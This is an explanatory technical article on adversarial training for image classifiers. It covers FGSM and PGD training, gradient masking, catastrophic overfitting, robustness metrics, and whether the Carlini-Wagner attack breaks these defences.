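# Adversarial training against evasion attacks, and whether the Carlini-Wagner attack breaks it

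## Evasion attacks and how robustness is counted

An evasion attack alters an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it, without changing the model or its training data. For example, a spammer might reword an email until a filter passes it, or someone might change the pixel values of a photograph until an image classifier mislabels it. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer crafts altered inputs to fool the model while it is still learning, and trains it to label them correctly. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented a set of attacks that search for the smallest change that alters a label. These became known as the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, a common test for defences. Whether it fully breaks adversarial training, as is sometimes claimed, depends heavily on what counts as a break.

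### Logits, gradients and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes in pixel values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class it can report. The softmax function raises e to each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that users read as probabilities. The label is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest softmax value because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

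A toy case makes most of what follows easy to check by hand. Take an image with only two pixels, a and b, and a classifier with only two classes, "bright" and "dark". Suppose the bright logit exceeds the dark one by

3a + 4b − 2.5

For an image with both pixels at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1. The classifier labels it bright with a margin of 1, which softmax converts to a probability of about 73%. An attacker who wants the label "dark" has to make the difference negative.

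The attacker can use the gradient with respect to the input to decide how to change the image. The gradient gives the rate at which the difference changes with each pixel. Here the rates are 3 for a and 4 for b, so darkening b helps the attacker slightly more than darkening a. This classifier is linear, so the gradient is the same at every image. In a deep network it varies from image to image, so attackers typically take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again.

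Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients this way in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Their attacker follows the gradient to lower the classifier's score and, whenever the altered input exceeds a maximum distance from the original, moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. They altered a handwritten "3" so that a classifier classified it as a "7", and also tested the method on a detector of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

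Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. For every sample they tried, they found a small change that was hard to see. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Accuracy on noisy images is therefore a very poor guide to how well a classifier withstands an attacker who searches for changes that fool it.

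Most of the evidence on the CW attack and adversarial training comes from three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs, and the usual task is to sort them into 1,000 classes.

### The size of a change

"Slightly altered" needs a measure, and researchers use four. In the two-pixel case they give four different answers to the question of how far the image at (0.5, 0.5) lies from a change of label:

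| Measure | What it counts | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels altered | 1 (b falls from 0.5 to 0.25) |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 1/4 (the same change) |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 1/5 (a falls by 0.12, b by 0.16) |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 1/7 (both fall by 1/7) |

Any further step in the same direction changes the label to "dark". The L2 figure follows because the difference falls fastest along the gradient, by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of length. Under L-infinity, the attacker may change every pixel by the full allowance, so each unit of allowance lowers the difference by 3 + 4 = 7.

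A defence needs a stated limit on the size of such changes, called the budget and often written epsilon. All the changes within the budget make up the perturbation set. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the margin in the toy case can fall by at most 0.7, which leaves 0.3, so no allowed change can flip the label. With a budget of 0.15, the margin can fall by 1.05, which is enough to flip the label, so whether the classifier is robust on this image depends on the budget.

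Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the measure as well as the budget. The best L2 change in the table moves b by 0.16, which exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.15. Someone who found only that change would record a failed attack, although the even change of 1/7 (about 0.143) is within the budget.

None of these measures tracks human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and reasonable budgets differ between image sets. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that people can often still read an MNIST digit under L-infinity noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. No classifier can withstand noise of 0.5, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same solid grey.

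### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The attacker may want the model to output any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The main distinction in knowledge is between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker has no such access but may still be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs.

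Attackers can also build their own model, attack it, and try the results on the real target, which is called a transfer attack. Biggio and colleagues trained a stand-in for their PDF detector on only 100 files, which they labelled by querying the detector, and evaded the real one almost as often as with full knowledge. Transfer was less reliable between the neural networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Adversarial examples that fooled the first network every time fooled the second 5.9% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes by more than half, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

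Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. How a defence works rarely stays secret, and robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

### Two kinds of attack and two kinds of score

A fixed-budget attack tries to maximise the model's loss L(f(x′), y) over all altered inputs x′ within a distance epsilon, the budget, of the original x. The loss grows as the model f does worse on the correct label y. A minimum-distance attack, such as CW, seeks the x′ closest to x that changes the label, however far away it is.

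One can convert between fixed-budget and minimum-distance results. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, runs fixed-budget attacks repeatedly to find the smallest budget at which they succeed, a procedure from earlier work. A minimum-distance attack yields one distance for each test image, so one can pick a budget afterward and count how many distances fall within it.

That count gives robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. Many papers report the attack success rate instead. The two add up to 100% only when accuracy on unaltered images is 100%, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack then fools it on 45 of those, robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% when it is calculated over the 90 images that the classifier had right, as in *Benchmarking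 Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

Success rates reported without a distance budget are even more misleading. With no limit on distance, an attacker can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a success rate below 100% for an unbounded attack as a sign that the attack was misapplied, and ask evaluators to report the distance instead. On the toy classifier, a minimum-distance attack has a 100% success rate, but robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.1 is also 100%, because every successful attack needs a larger change than that.

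In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested a network that other researchers had retrained to put adversarial examples into an extra class of their own. This defence is a relative of adversarial training, which would have given the examples their correct labels. The CW attack succeeded on 100% of MNIST images, but the defence raised the mean L2 distance to an adversarial example from 2.05 to 2.26, a gain of 10%. Carlini and Wagner rightly judged the defence ineffective, and the evidence for this is the small gain in distance, since the success rate would have been 100% even if the mean had risen to 8.

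Robust accuracy at a single budget is only one point on a curve. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting it at every budget, since the curves of two defences can cross. When they changed the budget from the one used by RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under L2. One defence may therefore be stronger than another only near the budget at which they were compared.

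### Bounds from attacks and bounds from proofs

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image. When an attack fails, there may still be one that a better attack would find. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and each distance that a minimum-distance attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. In the toy case, an attacker who altered only pixel a would need to lower it by 1/3 and might conclude that the minimum distance was more than twice its true value.

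In the early PDF experiments, for example, the neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked at first seemed much more robust than the other classifiers. This was because the networks' scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a term that pulled the altered file towards the features of legitimate files. This made the same networks much easier to evade, because the attack could now find adversarial examples that the first version had missed.

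A proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. The proof for the toy classifier is simple. Within an L-infinity budget of epsilon, the difference can fall by at most 7 × epsilon, so no adversarial example exists when epsilon is below 1/7. Deep networks are harder because they contain thousands of units that switch on or off as the input changes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the network as a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for every unit that could switch within the budget. Given enough time, a solver then either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. For one MNIST classifier at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, they found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the samples and proved that none exists for the rest, so its robust accuracy is exactly 95.62% and new attacks can't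 change that figure.

Usually the two bounds do not meet. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports both for an adversarially trained MNIST network, using 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. At an L-infinity budget of 0.10, a strong fixed-budget attack failed on 831 images, and the best proof method certified 791. Whether the network is robust on the remaining 40 is unknown. At 0.15 the figures were 626 and 535, a gap of 91. Cruder proof methods certified far fewer images, and one certified only 4 at the smaller budget. A low certified figure may therefore be due to a weak proof method, just as a high score under attack may be due to a weak attack.

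### What "fully broken" would have to mean

A definition of "fully broken" must limit the distance between an adversarial example and the original input. Without a limit, a defence would count as fully broken if the CW attack found an adversarial example for every input, however distant. That is true of every classifier that ever gives more than one label, including a perfect one.

Whether an attack breaks a defence depends on what was claimed for the defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5. An attacker who defeats it with some other kind of change has learned something useful about its practical value but has not broken it, because it was never claimed to resist that kind of change. Within the stated perturbation set, a defence is fully broken if robust accuracy falls to zero, or at least to about what an undefended model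 would score. If the claimed robust accuracy is 80% and an attack reduces it to 45%, the claim was wrong, but the defence still provides some robustness.

Adversarial training is also a family of methods, and breaking one network trained in one way does not show that the others are broken. The MNIST network above is a counterexample to the claim that they are all "fully broken", because no attack, including CW, can succeed on its 791 certified images at a budget of 0.10. It is a modest counterexample, since the images are easy and the budget is small. It is harder to determine how much robust accuracy remains under the CW attack at the larger budgets that defences claim to withstand, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where proofs are scarcer and most of the evidence has to come from attacks.

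## Training on single-step adversarial examples

Adversarial training has to keep generating new adversarial examples, because images that fool a network early in training may no longer fool it once its weights have changed. Szegedy and colleagues had trained a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but finding each adversarial image required a slow search. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with a single gradient step, which made adversarial training fast enough to be practical.

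### The fast gradient sign method

Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient of the loss has one number per pixel, and FGSM uses only the sign of each number. It adds epsilon to a pixel if raising that pixel increases the loss, and subtracts epsilon if lowering it does.

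For the two-pixel classifier described earlier, consider an image with both pixels at 0.5 and the correct label "bright". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Its derivative here is about −0.81 with respect to pixel a and −1.08 with respect to pixel b. Both are negative, so FGSM darkens both pixels. With a budget of 0.15, it changes the image to (0.35, 0.35). The difference between the logits is then 1.05 + 1.4 − 2.5 = −0.05, so the classifier labels the image "dark".

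Because the classifier is linear, both signs stay correct throughout FGSM's single step, so the attack achieves the largest drop possible within that budget, 7 × epsilon. FGSM is also optimal in this sense against any other linear two-class model.

In a deep network the gradient changes along the step, so a sign that was right at x may be wrong halfway through. FGSM finds the worst case for a linear approximation of the loss, so its strength depends on how close to linear the loss is across the perturbation set. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ordinary networks are close enough to linear for this to work well. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, FGSM shifts the score by ε × m × n, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large effect. Their experiments supported this argument, with FGSM raising one network's error rate on MNIST to 89.4% at an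 L-infinity budget of 0.25.

### The mixed loss and the first results

For training, they averaged the loss on each clean image with the loss on its FGSM version:

½ L(f(x), y) + ½ L(f(x′), y)

The training procedure recomputes x′ from the current weights each time, and both terms use the correct label y. On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of plus or minus epsilon per pixel left it at 86.2%, so the benefit came from the direction of the changes, not just their size.

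Error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size without adversarial training. Much of the original interest in the method was in this improvement.

The 17.9% figure is harder to interpret because the test used the same attack as the training. Robust accuracy at this budget was at most 82.1%, and a stronger attack might have reduced it much further.

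### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the method to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Oddly, FGSM made images easier to classify for a network trained on FGSM images. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by up to 8/255.

They attributed this effect, which they called label leaking, to FGSM's use of the correct label to compute the gradient. The resulting pattern of changes carries information about that label, and the network can learn to recognise the pattern. The effect disappeared when they used a single-step attack that doesn't need the correct label, because it pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

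This may not be the whole explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the correct labels. It suggests that, after single-step adversarial training, a step along the gradient at the clean image can lower the loss. If so, the problem is a misleading gradient, and changing the attack's target would not necessarily fix it.

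Almost all of the robustness gained from training on single-step examples was to single-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on the least-likely-class attack. On images altered by that attack at a budget of 16/255, its accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network, though its accuracy on clean images was 0.8 percentage points lower. When they repeated the step many times with a small step size, its accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Under an iterated version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 23.2% against 25.9%.

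### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why this training can fail. A network can have a low loss on single-step examples because no image within the budget has a high loss, which is what the developer wants. It can also have a low loss because its loss surface bends so sharply around each training image that the single step goes in a poor direction. The training objective does not distinguish between these outcomes.

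To illustrate the bad outcome with the toy classifier, suppose training adds a small ripple to the difference between the logits. The ripple changes the difference by less than 0.2, and only for images very close to (0.5, 0.5), but it reverses the gradient there, to −3 for a and −4 for b. With a budget of 0.15, FGSM now brightens both pixels and ends at (0.65, 0.65), where the difference is 2.05 and the classifier labels the image "bright" by a larger margin than before. The classifier still labels the image at (0.35, 0.35) "dark", so training has not removed the adversarial example. An attacker can get past the ripple by darkening both pixels by 0.05 before computing the gradient, which then gives the right direction, and can reach the adversarial example with the remaining 0.10.

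Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on the ImageNet network from Kurakin's study. On an ordinary network, the single-step attack reached on average 19% of an iterative attack's loss, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average, so the single-step attack was weaker because of their direction.

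They then tried the equivalent of the 0.05 head start, an attack that uses half the budget for a random step and the other half for a gradient step. Against the adversarially trained network, it raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% at the same total budget of 16/256. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%.

Transfer attacks also revealed the masking. The adversarially trained network misclassified 36.3% of single-step examples built on a different, undefended network, a higher rate than for examples built with full access to the adversarially trained network itself. An attacker with full access can also run the transfer attack, so a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one is weak, and its failures are little evidence that the defence works.

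### Ensemble adversarial training

When a network trains on single-step adversarial examples computed from its own weights, training can lower the loss by making those examples weaker. Tramèr and colleagues partly prevented this with ensemble adversarial training, which alternates between examples computed from the network being trained and examples computed from other networks that were already trained and then frozen. Training cannot weaken the examples from the frozen networks, because they do not depend on the new network's weights.

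Ensemble training helped against transfer attacks. Each network was tested on single-step and multi-step examples built on networks that had played no part in training. For one ImageNet architecture, the error rate under the most successful attack fell from 34.5% with ordinary single-step training to 27.0% with ensemble training, while the error rate on clean images was about 20% in both cases. The ensemble-trained network also came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defences.

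The gain mostly disappears against white-box attackers. Iterative attacks, and the attack with a random first step, fooled the ensemble-trained networks about as often as they fooled the network from Kurakin's study. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) likewise concluded that ensemble training is not an effective white-box defence, because projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the perturbation set after each, reliably finds adversarial examples for these networks. Ensemble training is therefore reasonable if the attacker has no access to the model, but that is a much weaker claim than robustness to any perturbation within a given budget.

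### Catastrophic overfitting

How well training on FGSM examples works depends heavily on the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They report that at large budgets these networks overfitted to the FGSM examples and showed no robustness to PGD. At smaller budgets the loss is often close to linear across the perturbation set, so FGSM produces nearly the same images as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train against.

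Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that the failure at larger budgets is sudden. A network can become fairly robust to PGD during FGSM training and then lose all of that robustness within an epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They named this catastrophic overfitting. They also found that starting the FGSM step from a random point in the perturbation set could prevent it. Their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255, under a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, were:

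| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD, for comparison | 82.46% | 50.69% |

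The random start brought single-step training within a few points of the robust accuracy of multi-step training, and training took 12 minutes instead of 69. But the same recipe with a longer step had zero robust accuracy. This failure can't be detected from clean accuracy, because the two networks with no robustness have some of the highest clean accuracies in the table.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a collapse during training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then the two attacks had been about equally damaging, with the average PGD loss never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. At the collapse, the gradient at an image stopped resembling the gradient at nearby points, as expected under gradient masking.

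Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed Wong and colleagues' suggestion that the random start works by giving the network more varied examples than plain FGSM, which moves every pixel by exactly the full budget. To test this, they ran PGD training with every pixel change pushed out to the full budget. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the lack of variety did no harm.

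Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the average change, and the straight-line approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. At a budget of 8/255, the recommended random start produces changes about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. When both runs stopped early enough to avoid a collapse, training with that plain step gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start. This is fairly convincing evidence that the random start avoids the problem without solving it.

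The collapse returns at larger budgets, as it should if this explanation is right. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Longer training can also bring the collapse back. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, so whether a network trained this way is robust may depend on when its developer stopped training.

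### Attempts to make single-step training reliable

Researchers have proposed many fixes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, for gradients that change direction between an image and a random point nearby, which allowed FGSM training at larger budgets. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used PGD training for a few batches (small groups of images that the network processes together) whenever a collapse occurred, and the network recovered each time. Other fixes, which *SORA* (2026) reviews, add more noise to the starting point or adapt the step size during training.

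The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that, just before the collapse, the FGSM step starts to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it, as in the toy classifier with the ripple. Penalising these cases prevented the collapse in its experiments. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. This is close to the original account of label leaking, with the FGSM change as the pattern.

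Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined why training does not reverse catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this path, 69–77% of the robustness disappeared, but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, so gradient descent on that loss does little to move the weights back.

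Pan's remedy is to test the network with PGD after every epoch and, if robustness has dropped sharply, reset the weights to their running average. The resets work only alongside extra loss terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and altered images close together, because in plain FGSM training the running average eventually drifts too. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs that used the extra terms without resets collapsed. Adding the resets prevented any collapse, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45% over four runs under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the method scored slightly higher than the multi-step reference with about half the computation.

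These are good results, but they come from the method's own author, and the baselines come from published runs of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of 21 fast training methods. Pan also observes that the failure came back in a new form after each earlier fix. The remedy depends on a multi-step attack to detect the collapse, and that attack has to be reasonably strong. During one collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack was defeating the network.

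### How far this form of the defence is broken

The original form of single-step training is fully broken, in the sense defined earlier, at the budgets that matter on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. PGD or an iterated version of FGSM, both of which work within a fixed budget, is enough to break it. A successful CW attack on such a network is therefore only weak evidence that CW is especially powerful, and it is no evidence about networks trained against stronger attacks.

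This conclusion does not apply to every network trained on single-step examples. Wong and colleagues trained a small MNIST network using random-start FGSM with a budget of 0.3, then checked it with the exact verification method of Tjeng and colleagues. At a budget of 0.1, its exact robust accuracy was 96.8%, against 96.7% for the same network trained with PGD. At 0.3, exact verification was too large to compute, but the network still classified 88.77% of the images correctly under a PGD attack.

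## Training on multi-step adversarial examples

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single-step attack in adversarial training with PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under a PGD attack, while a network of the same design trained on FGSM examples fell to 0.0% under the same attack. They also defined exactly what adversarial training should minimise, and much later work starts from that objective.

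### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the perturbation set S:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation is the problem that any fixed-budget attack tries to solve. The outer minimisation is the developer's problem of finding weights for which even the worst change does little harm. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

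The loss has no separate term for clean images, unlike the mixed loss of Goodfellow and colleagues. Such a term isn't strictly needed, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered image, whose loss can't exceed the maximum over the set.

With the usual logarithmic loss, if an image's worst-case loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct label has a probability above 50% everywhere in the set, so no permitted change can alter the predicted label. For the two-pixel classifier and the image at (0.5, 0.5), the worst-case loss is about 0.55 at a budget of 0.1 and about 0.72 at a budget of 0.15, so it exceeds log 2 only at the larger budget.

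FGSM training fits the same formula, with a single gradient step as a rough solution to the inner problem.

### The PGD attack and the training loop

PGD starts from a random point x′ in the perturbation set and repeats one update:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x′), y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves x′ to the nearest point of the perturbation set. For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel's change to between −epsilon and epsilon. Cevher (2023) points out in *Mathematics of Data* that the name "projected gradient descent" is a misnomer, since the attack performs gradient ascent on the loss.

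The toy classifier with the ripple shows why the extra steps help. At a budget of 0.15, the ripple made FGSM step in the wrong direction. Suppose PGD starts at (0.58, 0.44) with a step size of 0.05. The ripple doesn't affect the gradient there, so PGD darkens both pixels at every step until they reach their limit of 0.35. Pixel b reaches it after two steps and pixel a after five. The attack ends at (0.35, 0.35), which the classifier labels "dark". PGD would have moved in the wrong direction only if it had started very close to the original image.

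The training loop puts this attack inside ordinary training:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its perturbation set.
3. Apply the PGD update K times to each image, with the weights fixed.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, with the images now fixed, and change the weights by a small step that lowers this loss.
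5. Discard the altered images and take the next batch.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8/255 and 7 steps of size 2/255. They gave each image only one random start per epoch because it would get a new one in the next epoch.

### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The update in step 4 treats the worst change to an image as fixed, even though that change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s about functions defined as maxima, justifies this under certain conditions. If the perturbation set is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, and exactly one change attains the maximum, then the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that change.

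We can check this on the toy classifier. At a budget of 0.1, the worst version of the image at (0.5, 0.5) is (0.4, 0.4), where the difference between the logits is 0.3. If the weight on pixel a increases from 3 to 3.1 and the altered image is held fixed, the difference rises by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Solving the attacker's problem again with the new weight gives a difference of 1.05 − 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.34, which is also a rise of 0.04.

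Real networks do not meet these conditions. Their loss is not smooth, because common components such as ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input) put kinks in it. Mądry and colleagues considered the kinks harmless because they take up a vanishingly small share of the space, so training should almost never land on one. Versions of the theorem also exist for functions with kinks, such as the one in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

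These versions still require a true maximum, and PGD finds only local ones. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that an attack that stops short of the maximum may give the developer a useless update direction, or none at all. Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the update at least lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that region. This argument is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original objective requires.

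Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the gradient at any one worst change gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false because it omits the uniqueness condition. When several changes tie for worst, an update based on one of them can raise the worst-case loss, however small the step.

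Cevher gives a counterexample. Let the model have a single weight w, let the attacker choose δ between −1 and 1, and let the loss be w × δ. The worst-case loss is then |w|. At w = 0 every δ gives the same loss, and if the attack returns δ = 1, the update pushes w below zero. This raises the worst-case loss, because |w| is smallest at w = 0. The original proof established that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. Its next step, that the loss therefore falls in the opposite direction, holds for smooth functions but fails at a kink such as w = 0.

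Ties or near-ties may well be common. In a talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points end at perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses. The counterexample strictly applies only to exact ties, but because each weight update has a finite length, a step that lowers the loss on one altered image may still raise it on another whose loss was almost as high. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same problem for language classifiers.

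This appears to matter little in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training on both datasets. Latorre and colleagues designed an alternative that combines many near-worst changes into one update. It gained robustness faster early in training on networks with smooth components and without batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values. Plain PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

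Alternating between attack and update is also not generally guaranteed to converge. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that it may not converge even for a linear classifier if the attacker and classifier take turns making their best response to each other, although a robust solution exists in their model. So the theory makes the weight update plausible, but the case for PGD training has to rest on measurements.

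### How well PGD solves the attacker's problem

The loss of a deep network is a complicated function of the image, with many local maxima, so a simple attack might not find a good one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses were closely concentrated, with no outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

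The runs ended at different points. The distances between these points were close to those expected between random points in the perturbation set, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So there seem to be many separate maxima of about the same height, which means that it doesn't much matter which one PGD reaches.

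This is good evidence that more restarts of the same attack would add little on those images, but weaker evidence that PGD finds the highest maxima. Ten images are a small sample, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that gradient methods rarely find. The concentration of losses alone would not rule out gradient masking either, since 100,000 runs that all got stuck in similar places would also give similar losses.

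From these results they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find inputs with significantly higher loss than PGD finds. If so, a network that resists PGD resists every such "first-order" attack. They compared this with cryptography, which also provides security only against attackers with limited computation. To refute the conjecture, an attack using only gradients would have to stay within the budget and reduce the accuracy of a network trained this way far below what a well-run PGD attack achieves.

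In *MNIST challenge* (2017), Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack a second network. They published its training code, and later its weights, and ranked the submitted attacks. PGD with 100 steps reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52% from a single start and 89.62% with 50 restarts. The strongest submission, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, and a version of PGD with differently chosen starting points reduced it to 88.13%. In *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), accuracy was 47.04% under 20-step PGD from one start, 45.21% with ten restarts, and 44.71% under the strongest listed attack, from August 2018.

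On these two networks, the conjecture therefore held up fairly well, though "significantly better" was never quantified. The single-start figures also show how much PGD's results depend on running it properly. The Square Attack result is a little hard to reconcile with the idea that gradients are all an attacker needs. This attack uses only the model's outputs, yet it reduced accuracy on MNIST to 88.25%. At least 137 of the 10,000 test images must have withstood PGD with 50 restarts but not the Square Attack, so PGD missed some adversarial examples.

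### The original results

The networks that Mądry and colleagues report on in the paper itself had the following accuracies:

| Test | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training, one start | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD attack reported | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
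| PGD examples transferred from a second network trained the same way | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

For comparison, FGSM alone reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4% when it was trained only on clean images. The paper's white-box PGD attacks on the CW loss reduced accuracy slightly less than its strongest attacks on the usual loss.

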